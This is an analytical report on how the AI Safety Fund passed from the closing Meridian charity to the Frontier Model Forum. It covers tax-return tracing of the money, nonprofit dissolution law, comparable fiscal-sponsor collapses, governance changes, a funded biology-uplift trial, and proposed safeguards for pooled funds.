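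The funders could have known about the institute's financial weakness from the start. Its free reserves were negative $1.1 million on 30 September 2023, 25 days before the companies announced the AISF. Its tax return for that year was not yet available, but the funders could have asked for a current balance sheet before handing over $10 million. The return was due in August 2024 at the latest, three months before the first open calls.

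### Where the $11.2 million went

Meridian Prime's final tax return covers the year to September 2025. In the data that Siviq republishes, the charity reported no income, expenses or grants for that year, although it ran three calls for proposals. A single entry under "other changes in net assets" reduces its opening net assets of $11,206,337 to zero. Meridian Prime explained that during the wind-up it had lost critical financial and administrative staff and access to its financial management system.

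Anyone who stopped there might think that $11.2 million had vanished. A separate schedule for organisations that are closing accounts for most of it.

| Date in 2025 | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Frontier Model Forum | $7,000,000 |
| 26 June | EarthShare | $141,371 |
| 1 August | EarthShare | $61,442 |
| 12 August | Frontier Model Forum | $554,260 |
| 12 August | Meridian Institute | $413,674 |
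| | **Total** | **$8,170,747** |

The FMF received $7,554,260, most of it within 30 days of Meridian's announcement. According to Siviq, the FMF's 2024 return listed total assets of about $1.0 million, so the first transfer alone was seven times that amount.

About $3.04 million of the opening net assets does not appear in the schedule. The most likely explanation is the AISF's first round of grants, worth $4 million, none of which Meridian Prime had recorded as grants by September 2024. Running costs would also explain some of the difference, as would any part of the $2.5 million owed to Meridian Prime that was never paid. Because the first round was larger than the difference, Meridian Prime had probably either recorded some of those grants the year before under another label or received new money since.

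A rough calculation also suggests that a large loss is unlikely. If the AISF had $12 million, spent $4 million on its first round and passed $7.55 million to the FMF, that leaves about $450,000, a plausible amount for running costs. This can't replace an audit, because the $12 million is a round number and the fund earned interest.

The smaller payments are harder to interpret. Two payments to EarthShare, an environmental charity, total $202,813. That is close to the $211,582 the Rockefeller Foundation had granted Meridian Prime for regional food systems, so the same project may have been moving to a new sponsor. The payment to the Meridian Institute was more than three times Meridian Prime's unrestricted net assets at the start of the year. It would have been proper if it paid for staff time on restricted projects, and Meridian Prime had owed about $2.0 million a year earlier, though it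 is unclear for what. But the return describes the payment only as a transfer of cash. Cavanaugh chaired both boards, which is common among linked charities but makes a fuller explanation more desirable.

According to Siviq's *Meridian Implementation Fund*, a third Meridian body, an advocacy organisation, refunded $200,000 to three anonymous donors on 18 June and sent $175,368 to the institute in August. Meridian Prime listed no refunds. The advocacy organisation gave the same explanation of lost staff and records, and its president did not sign the tax return until 17 August 2026, 15 months after the announcement. Tax returns can show where a closed charity's money went, but usually too late for a grantee to act.

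### What the law requires

When a charity closes, the restricted money it holds must still go to its original purpose. Colvin calls the restriction a "trust commitment" in *Doing Right by the Projects* (2012). A successor takes on the same commitment. For example, the FMF could not lawfully spend the AISF's restricted gifts on its members' conferences just because Meridian had closed.

If a 501(c)(3) charity dissolves, federal tax rules also require its other assets to go to exempt purposes or to a government. Its founding documents or state law must ensure this, and its directors cannot divide the assets among themselves. Before passing anything on, the charity pays its debts from its general funds and returns any gifts whose terms require their return.

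The federal rule does not exclude a business league such as the FMF, as long as the money stays dedicated to charitable work. Another charity would be simpler and safer, because its whole budget must serve charitable purposes.

Grantees usually have little power to enforce any of this. Enforcement is mainly the responsibility of the state attorney general, who can go to court if a charity breaches its duty. States differ on whether a closing charity must notify the attorney general first. Meridian Prime, a Colorado charity, reported that it did not have to, so the $7 million could move to the FMF without a regulator reviewing the transfer beforehand.

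Enforcement after an administrator closes can be slow and unsatisfying, and an organisation that has already spent the money has little left to repay. ZeroDivide, a Californian charity, was the fiscal sponsor of a project called Renaissance Journalism when it collapsed. The Ford Foundation and two other foundations complained to the state attorney general in 2016. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the foundations had received neither an accounting nor an apology, and that nobody had accused ZeroDivide's staff or board of enriching themselves. The attorney general eventually filed a complaint that put the misappropriated donations to the project at about $530,000, according to the Chronicle.

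The law also lets a closing charity choose from a wide range of successors. Google's charitable arm, the Rockefeller Foundation and a Canadian government agency set up the Lacuna Fund in 2020 to pay for datasets that help AI systems serve poorer countries. In July 2025, Meridian's role in this pooled fund passed to research institutions in Africa and Latin America, including the University of Pretoria and Chile's national AI centre (Lacuna Fund, 2025). These institutions are close to the people the fund served, whereas the AISF went to an association of its company funders.

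Funders can plan for an administrator's closure by naming a successor in the gift agreement or by requiring the administrator to return unspent money. The AISF's gift agreements are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the FMF was the planned successor or the first body willing to take the fund.

### When the administrator has mixed the money

These rules are much less useful if the money is already gone. Suppose an administrator keeps $10 million in one bank account for three pooled funds: $6 million for AI safety, $3 million for climate and $1 million for health. A large client leaves, and the administrator is $200,000 a month short for salaries and rent. It takes the shortfall from the shared account, intending to repay it when the next contract comes in.

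The contract never comes. Ignoring any grants paid in the meantime, the account holds $8 million after ten months, while the administrator's books still show $10 million owed to the three funds. Nobody outside notices, because every grant payment still goes through. When the administrator then closes, the AI safety fund's loss depends on how the remaining money is divided.

| What happens to the money | AI safety fund receives | AI safety fund loses |
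|---|---|---|
| Each fund had its own account, which the administrator left alone | $6.0 million | Nothing |
| The three funds share the $8 million in proportion | $4.8 million | $1.2 million |
| As above, but a landlord and former staff, owed $500,000, share equally with the funds | $4.57 million | $1.43 million |
| The climate and health funds withdraw everything before the closure | $4.0 million | $2.0 million |

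In the last row, the AI safety fund loses the equivalent of about four average grants from the AISF's second round because it was the last to leave. Each fund therefore has a reason to withdraw at the first rumour of trouble, even though a rush of withdrawals may force the administrator to close. A court might try to trace whose money the administrator spent, and might rank restricted gifts ahead of ordinary debts, so real outcomes are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Keeping each fund's money in a separate account avoids this dispute at little cost.

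Colvin also recommends requiring a second signature on large payments, sending the board frequent statements of the sponsor's unrestricted money, and giving each project access to its own balance. He offers a test that outsiders can apply to a charity's tax return. If unrestricted net assets are negative and total assets are less than the restricted funds, the sponsor may have spent its projects' money. The imaginary administrator meets both conditions, with $8 million in assets against $10 million in restricted funds. The Meridian Institute met only the first, since its total assets of $20.7 million far exceeded its restricted funds. Funders applying the test would have seen that Meridian was financially weak but found no sign that it had spent any project's money.

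A return can appear almost two years after the trouble starts, so Colvin advises projects to ask for balance sheets more often.

### Sponsors that lost their projects' money

The International Humanities Center, a fiscal sponsor in California, is a clear example of the problem Colvin describes. Its unrestricted net assets had been negative since 2008, so its projects could have seen the risk and left in 2009. It still had more than 200 projects at the end of 2011, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. By early January 2012, some of them had learned that it was out of business. Payments had stopped, the website was down and nobody answered the phones, the magazine reported.

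Forty-nine of the groups put their losses at $928,064, an average of about $19,000 each (Snyder 2012, *Up To 200 Charities May Be Hurt By This Nonprofit Fraud*). Some could not work out what they had lost, because donors had paid the centre online and the groups suspected that it had never credited them with the gifts. The FBI and the state attorney general's office looked into the missing funds, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2012). Colvin mentions a sponsor of documentary films that failed in a similar way in 1997.

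The San Francisco Parks Alliance was larger and much better connected. It raised money for the city's parks and was the fiscal sponsor of about 80 community groups. KQED, a local broadcaster, wrote that the groups used it "as a bank", which Colvin warns a fiscal sponsor is not. In 2025 the Alliance's leaders admitted spending at least $3.8 million in restricted money on operating costs. The San Francisco City Attorney pointed out that many of those funds were only for projects the city had approved.

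At least one of the Alliance's partners knew it might be in financial trouble before it closed. In a June 2024 letter obtained by 48 Hills (2025), Phil Ginsburg, who ran the city's parks department, told the Alliance's director he had heard the organization was short of cash. According to the same report, Ginsburg did not tell the mayor until April 2025. Board minutes published by Mission Local (2025) show that he asked the Alliance for written assurances about $869,000 in his department's accounts. Most of the small groups had no such access to the board, and the closure surprised them.

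The encyclopedia article *San Francisco Parks Alliance* reports that the organisation closed with $1.6 million in assets and $4.6 million in debts, including more than $1 million owed to the city despite the warning. If creditors shared the assets in proportion to what they were owed and the closure itself cost nothing, each would get about 35 cents on the dollar. The director of Sutro Stewards, a habitat restoration group, said in Pena (2025), *SF nonprofit subpoenaed after community groups report millions in donation money missing*, that the group had close to $200,000 in reserves with the Alliance. It would recover about $70,000 on those terms.

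A sponsor can also lose money without spending it on itself. The Federation of Neighborhood Centers in Philadelphia let some projects spend more than they had, in effect using other projects' balances. An adviser who worked with the federation told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there seemed to be no nefarious intent. The adviser's organisation recommended that the federation close its sponsorship programme and "stop trying to catch up".

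The loss of more than $400,000 would be smaller than the average grant in the AISF's second round. But in WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’*, the founder of one sponsored group described people laying off staff, moving home and having their cars towed. A university can usually pay a researcher for a few months while a grant is late, but a three-person non-profit often cannot.

### Closures that kept the money safe

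The Open Collective Foundation, another US fiscal sponsor, closed with much more warning. It announced it would dissolve by the end of 2024 and stopped taking donations on 15 March. One of its projects, the Asian Food Collective, told supporters that it still had access to its money and would carry on as planned (Hanna 2024, *Update on Asian Food Collective's fiscal sponsor*). The project's founder was already talking to possible new sponsors. Recurring donations were on hold in the meantime, and some donors probably never restarted them. Even an orderly closure can cost a group future income when its current balance is safe.

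Effective Ventures, which hosted several organisations in the effective altruism movement, had accepted money linked to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. A bankrupt company's estate can try to recover money the company gave away. Effective Ventures settled with the estate and released its projects to become independent or find other hosts. Projects inside one charity share its legal risks, so a claim over one project's donations can threaten another project that received none of them, including an AI safety fund inside a large host. Meridian Prime was less exposed because it held little besides the AISF.

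The closest parallel to Meridian is Arabella Advisors, a company that ran operations for several large charities. Like Meridian, it employed the staff while separate charities held the money. When Arabella closed in late 2025, its clients kept the staff together. A new company, Sunflower Services (2025), announced that it was buying Arabella's sponsorship business, including its systems and operations team. The New Venture Fund, an Arabella client, was the main investor, and two other clients contributed.

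This account comes from the buyer's press release, which is unlikely to emphasize problems. The approach still looks better for grantees than moving only the money, because the people who know the grants move too. Meridian Prime had only $121,114 in unrestricted money, so it could not have bought out the institute's AISF team. The AISF's funders could have afforded to pay a few programme staff until the awards were made, but it is not known whether any offered.

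### The Long-Term Future Fund's planned end

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, while it still had money and its host was still operating. The fund's outgoing lead explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other grantmakers now cover much of its field, and that its managers had opportunities they thought were more valuable.

The fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, was also part of the reason. Some of the grants the lead found most exciting, such as those to individuals, companies or work close to politics, created legal and reputational risks for the centre. Over time, the lead had begun to avoid proposals that would be difficult for the centre, so the centre influenced the fund's grants without rejecting any. The lead considered this a reasonable trade for the centre to make.

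Of the remaining balance of about $3.7 million, the managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects and gave about $0.9 million to the new Transformative AI Fund. They didn't pass on the old fund's name because the lead thought that its record reflected particular people's judgment and that a new team should earn its own reputation. The AISF, by contrast, kept its name when everyone running it changed. Keeping the name is convenient for funders, but researchers may assume that the AISF is as independent as it was under Meridian.

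Applicants had an easier time than applicants to the AISF did. The managers kept considering pending applications and shared them with other funders only if the applicant had agreed. They also promised to tell applicants directly if they transferred an application to the new fund.

The weak point is a conflict of interest. Much of the $2.8 million was to go through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the S-process. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, had just started the platform. Lightcone waived its 5% fee, which would have been at most $140,000. One reader replied that the more important bias is in who gets the grants, since many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. Waiving the fee does not address that bias. A new platform also benefits from having more money in its first round, whether or not it charges a fee.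 However, donors had given to the fund because they trusted these managers' judgment, and the managers disclosed the tie before spending the money.

### What grantees can lose

| Closure | Payments | Contracts | Staff | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meridian | At least $7.55 million reached the successor, but applicants waited until November | Any unfinished grant needed a new administrator | Most lost their jobs | Meridian Prime lost access to its accounts |
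| International Humanities Center | Stopped | Nobody remained to honour them | Unreachable | Groups got conflicting explanations |
| San Francisco Parks Alliance | At least $3.8 million misspent | Groups had to claim as creditors | Dismissed almost at once | The city subpoenaed former leaders for answers |
| Open Collective Foundation | Balances available, new donations stopped | Groups needed a new sponsor | Not known | Not known |
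| Long-Term Future Fund | No reported loss | New applications went elsewhere | Managers left by choice | Shared with the applicant's permission |

A group's potential loss depends largely on how much of its grant is still unpaid. If the rest never arrives, the group may have to lay off the people running its study, and if they were halfway through testing volunteers, the data already collected may be useless. Paying in advance therefore protects grantees if the administrator closes, as well as if a funder takes offense.

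A grant agreement may remain in force after its administrator closes but be hard to use. Suppose a cybersecurity group needs a three-month extension because the model it was testing is no longer available. The administrator's programme officer has left, its general counsel is busy with creditors, and its successor does not yet know whether it has taken over the agreement. A clause that names the successor and lets grantees keep working on the existing terms until the handover would prevent most of these problems.

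Unwritten promises are also lost when staff leave. If a programme officer told a group by phone that it could publish without asking, the group has no proof once that officer leaves. Grantees can protect themselves by asking for such assurances in writing and keeping their own copies of every agreement, report and payment record. These precautions are important because an administrator can lose access to its own accounts, as Meridian Prime did within months.

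When records survive, they can go to someone the researcher did not expect. AISF applicants sent their unpublished ideas to Meridian Prime, but the FMF, the companies' own association, must have received at least the winning proposals to make the awards. Neither Meridian nor the FMF has disclosed whether anyone asked the applicants before passing on their work.

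## What changes when a funders' body takes over the fund

Researchers who applied to the AISF in January 2025 sent their proposals to Meridian, a charity that none of the funders controlled. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the industry body of the four companies that had paid into the fund, decided the awards that November. Someone had to take over when Meridian closed, but the role could have gone to an organization other than the FMF.

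The AI Safety Fund's notice of the transfer presented the choice of the FMF as an advantage, citing its "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research spending to new safety priorities. Further down, the same page still stated that Meridian administered the fund independently. Only a copy of the page seems to survive.

### Which rules survived

The FMF has mostly stopped mentioning Meridian's rules, but it has not announced that it dropped any of them. Some of the changes below are therefore certain, and others are guesses based on what it no longer mentions.

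| | Under Meridian | Since mid-2025 | How firm is this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the fund | Meridian Prime, a charity | The FMF, a 501(c)(6) business league | Certain |
| Who approves grants | Apparently Meridian Prime | The FMF. Whether its board or its staff decide is not public. | Certain that it is the FMF |
| Advisory committee | Part of the 2023 plan | The FMF no longer mentions one | Probably gone |
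| Conflict-of-interest policy | Applicants had to meet it | The FMF's page on the fund has none | Unknown whether it still applies |
| Statement of independence from the funders | In all three open calls | Absent from the FMF's page | Certain |
| Way in for new applicants | Open calls and an interest form | Neither | Certain as of August 2026 |
| Purpose of the money | Research "from across the diverse field of AI safety" | "Narrowly-scoped research projects" | Certain |

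The change is clearest in the Frontier Model Forum's web page about the fund. In an earlier version, the Forum wrote that Meridian Prime administered the AISF "independently", linked to the fund's own website, and invited researchers interested in future rounds to fill in a form. The current version omits all three. The Forum still promises to support "independent research", but that phrase describes the researchers, not the people who choose them.

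It was honest of the FMF to drop the statement of independence, because a fund run by its funders' association is not independent of its funders. Meridian Prime had also promised that criticising the funders would not rule a proposal out. The FMF could have kept that promise but has not repeated it.

The advisory committee probably ended when Meridian's role did. The FMF didn't mention outside experts when it announced the second-round winners, and it would have had good reason to if they were still advising on grants. But the committee may have advised on that round without being mentioned.

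The conflict-of-interest policy is hard to replace. Under an ordinary policy, people who work for a company stand aside when a proposal concerns that company's products. This is easy to apply when a committee has one or two company experts. If the FMF applied it to its own board, nobody could vote on a proposal to compare models from all six member companies. Only Amazon and Meta could vote on a proposal about the four founding companies, and they compete with those companies.

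Judging by the titles in the Frontier Model Forum's annual report, at least four of its six board members work on policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. People in such jobs have more reason than most engineers to worry about how a study will look. The board may leave individual grants to the Forum's staff, as many boards do, but it oversees that staff.

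### The remaining money

After the second round, the FMF had at most about $2.35 million left of the money it received from Meridian Prime, ignoring interest and running costs. That would pay for fewer than five grants of average size.

With so little money, a narrow scope is sensible. At the second round's success rate, an open call for five grants would draw about 45 proposals, 40 of them written for nothing. But the FMF wants to target "urgent bottlenecks", and people disagree about what those are. An AI company might think the most urgent problem is that tests of its models take too long, while a critic might think it is the lack of evidence on whether companies keep their safety promises. Under Meridian, researchers could at least comment on the agenda through a form.

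The fund may be close to its end. The FMF used to write that support for the AISF "comes from" its eight funders and now writes that it "has come from" them. The change is small, but it fits the plan to spend "remaining funds", and the FMF has announced no new contributions.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 11 items dated from January to July 2026. Judging by their titles, none announces a grant, a call for proposals or the results of an AISF project. Their subjects include incident reporting, the security of AI agents, and nuclear security. One brief is about adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model without permission. The FMF's members have both commercial and safety reasons to care about this.

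The FMF also sent comments to a US government agency in March 2026 and testified at a congressional hearing on AI security in June. It says it does not lobby, and giving evidence is normal for an industry body. But it now advises the government on AI risks while choosing which outsiders get AISF money to study them. If one of those studies contradicted the FMF's testimony, FMF staff would have a reason to regret funding it that Meridian's staff would not have had.

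### The FMF's own laboratory study

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) also makes grants outside the AISF. On 13 June 2025, two days after the first $7 million arrived from Meridian Prime, the FMF announced the laboratory study it was funding with Sentinel Bio. It did not name the research group, give the size of the grant or explain how it had chosen the recipient. It presented the study separately from the AISF's projects but gave an AISF e-mail address for questions, so outsiders cannot be sure which budget the money came from.

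Eight months later, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports a trial by Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. This is almost certainly the study the FMF had announced. They do not mention the announcement, but their trial has the same design, laboratory safety level and two funders, and it began 13 days after the announcement. They also thank a third funder, the Packard Foundation, which is one of the AISF's eight funders.

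The team recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and divided them at random into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, they used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to work out for themselves which reagents they needed.

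The main test was whether a participant could complete all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% to 55.3%) and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

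This is much weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The team had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the team pooled the tasks in a later analysis, it estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

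### How independent was the board?

The FMF had promised that an "independent advisory board" would control the release of the results. According to Hong and colleagues, the FMF and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on this board, which also advised on the design and authorised publication. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists the board's ten members, including Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director.

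So the board was not independent of the funders in the sense most readers of the announcement would have assumed. How much this matters depends on the voting rule, which is not public. The two funders could not have outvoted the other eight members if a majority was enough, but either could have blocked the paper if the board had to be unanimous.

The researchers also consulted the funders about the design before the trial began, but report that funders "did not hold authority over design or implementation". They thank staff from all six of the FMF's member companies, three of which made the models under test, for help with design and operations.

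The team did, however, take precautions that would have made the results hard to manipulate. It registered the trial's main question before the participants started, and its analysis plan before anyone knew which participants had used AI. An independent statistician assigned the groups, the people judging the samples did not know who had made them, and the code is public. A funder who disliked the outcome would have had to ask for changes that other researchers could notice. The team also reported both the null result and the signs of a modest benefit in the abstract, where a company looking for reassurance might have preferred only the null result.

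The paper appeared 180 days after the last laboratory session, which included time for the analysis, the writing and the board's review, so the board cannot have delayed it for very long. But the main result was comfortable for the companies. If the trial had found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the paper would have been riskier to publish and more embarrassing for the companies. An outsider could not have told whether the board was delaying it because of the risk or the embarrassment.

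The FMF could largely solve this problem next time, giving up only some control, by letting its representative advise the board without a vote and publishing the dates when the board received and approved the paper.

### What closeness is worth

The laboratory study also shows why someone might want the FMF to run a research fund. Participants used models without safety filters, which normally requires the developers' cooperation, and staff at all three developers helped with the trial. Meridian Prime would probably have struggled to get the same access from three competing companies.

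Continuity was another advantage. The Frontier Model Forum knew the fund, had announced it, and could accept $7 million within a month of Meridian's notice. It kept to the subjects of Meridian's calls. It also funded at least some work that could embarrass its members, such as FAR.AI's project "Quantifying the Safety-Adversary Gap in Large Language Models", which a body that wanted only flattering research would probably have avoided.

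The case for speed is weaker. The awards came almost five months after the first transfer. A new administrator with no connection to the fund might have needed even longer, since it would have had to hire staff and learn the history first. The realistic alternative in June 2025 may well have been no awards until 2026.

The companies also had influence before the takeover. The FMF had picked the broad subject and written the definition of a frontier model, and company experts may have sat on the advisory committee. In the invented example from the discussion of real authority, the companies' experts settled 63% of cases without any formal power, and the administrator's own judgment settled another 30%. A takeover puts that 30% at risk, and those are the cases in which an independent administrator knows enough to fund a study the companies would have advised against. Losing them would therefore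 hurt critics more than losing a typical 30% of cases.

The change was hardest on applicants. Suppose a small group had proposed to test whether one member company's safeguards fail under pressure. It wrote the proposal for Meridian, waited ten months, and then got an offer of $475,000 from the FMF, on whose board that company sits. Some readers will discount the group's findings if it accepts, especially any that favour the company, but it may have to lay people off if it refuses. Few groups would refuse, so outsiders could not judge from the FMF's acceptance rate whether grantees were happy with the arrangement.

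The FMF has also made it less clear who deserves credit for the earlier grants. In the annual report, its executive director wrote that "we allocated more than $10m" through the FMF's partnership with the AISF. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, so that figure must include the first round, which was awarded by Meridian Prime, then described by the FMF as an independent administrator. It may also include some of the FMF's direct grants. Someone who reads only the annual report could easily conclude that the FMF chose all 23 projects, which is unfair to the 12 groups that Meridian picked.

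Giving the money to the FMF was defensible in an emergency, but letting it also choose the grants, without disclosing who reviewed the proposals, is much harder to defend. The FMF could have held the money and signed the contracts while a panel of outsiders chose the grants. If three reviewers had each spent three hours on each of 100 proposals, at $150 an hour, the panel would have cost $135,000, less than a third of an average grant. It would have cost less if Meridian's evaluators had already scored some of the proposals.

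### Terms to agree before the money arrives

The funders and Meridian could have settled most of these questions in their 2023 gift agreements, and may have settled some privately. The terms below would help any pooled fund whose donors have a stake in the results.

A named successor would have saved Meridian from looking for another organisation to run the fund while laying off its own staff. Applicants could also have seen in advance who might judge their work. But funders have to choose a successor years ahead, and it may have closed, changed its mission or lost interest by the time they need it. Naming two organisations in order of preference reduces that risk. A successor may reasonably want a small annual fee for staying ready.

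The Safe AI Forum, which runs international meetings of scientists on extreme AI risks, began in 2023 as a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, both sides always meant the arrangement to be temporary, and the project moved out after it had obtained its own charitable status. The AISF was already partly independent, because Meridian Prime was a separate charity. With two or three employees of its own, it might have outlasted the institute, but it would have had to pay for salaries, insurance and accounts that it could otherwise share.

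The successor's powers need to be defined as well as its identity. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, when the Long-Term Future Fund closed, the incoming head of its successor could make recommendations about the remaining money, but the outgoing managers had the final decision, so the people who had invited the applications decided on them. Under the same rule, Meridian's evaluators would have decided the AISF's second round, and the FMF would have taken control from the next grant. The rule works only if the evaluators are still available, and outside reviewers on short contracts are easier to keep than staff who have just lost their jobs.

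Meridian Prime moved most of the money 30 days after the institute announced its closure, which left little time to compare possible hosts. A six-month notice period would have allowed a short competition. But an administrator can't honour a notice period if it can't pay its staff, so it needs a reserve that it can use only for this purpose. Keeping two programme officers for six months, at $150,000 a year each including overheads, would cost $150,000, or 1.25% of a $12 million fund. Donors would get the reserve back if the administrator never closed.

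A separate account for the AISF is more useful now that the FMF runs the fund, because the FMF also has its own work to pay for. It would not have prevented any known loss earlier, since Meridian Prime already kept the fund's money apart from the institute's. If the FMF kept the AISF's money in a separate account and published the balance once a year, outsiders would know how much of the $2.35 million remained and whether any had been spent on the FMF's own staff. The extra bookkeeping would cost little.

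Grant agreements should be transferable, so that a new administrator can take over payments and extensions without renegotiating every contract. This would have mattered to any first-round group that was still working when Meridian closed. But a transfer could leave a researcher who signed with a charity under contract to an industry trade association. A fair clause would let grantees leave within, say, 60 days of a transfer and keep what they had already earned. The fund would have to accept the risk of paying for half a study and getting nothing publishable, which could easily waste $200,000.

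Meridian Prime's loss of access to its own accounts is the best argument for storing copies of records elsewhere. If an outside accountant had held a monthly copy of the ledger and the signed agreements, Meridian Prime could have filed a proper final tax return. Proposals and reviewers' comments need more care. A biosecurity proposal may describe how to get dangerous information out of a model, and every extra copy could leak. Researchers may also not want a competitor or a funder to read their proposals. The fund could ask applicants on the form which bodies may receive their proposal if the administrator closes. Those who refuse would keep control over who sees it but would have to spend time applying again.

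The remaining term deals with the loss of distance between the funders and the fund. Funders can require their consent before a successor takes over, or they can bar themselves and any body they control from taking over.

Requiring the funders' consent would have given the four philanthropists a say about the FMF, though they may have had one anyway and may have approved. But if all eight funders have to agree, one of them can hold up the transfer while grantees wait for payment. With the same odds of an objection as in the earlier veto example, a candidate would win unanimous approval only 43% of the time. If it needed approval from three of the four companies and three of the four philanthropists, it would succeed about 90% of the time, and neither group could impose its choice on the other.

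Exclusion would have ruled the FMF out. Researchers would have found this option the most reassuring, because they could have relied on it when they applied instead of guessing how the philanthropists would vote. It is also the option most likely to leave a fund without an administrator, since few organisations both understand AI safety and have the staff to run a $7 million fund at short notice. The funders could allow for this by letting an excluded body act as a caretaker for up to a year, only paying existing grants. The FMF could then still have received the money in June 2025, but the 100 or so applicants would have had to wait for someone else to choose among them.
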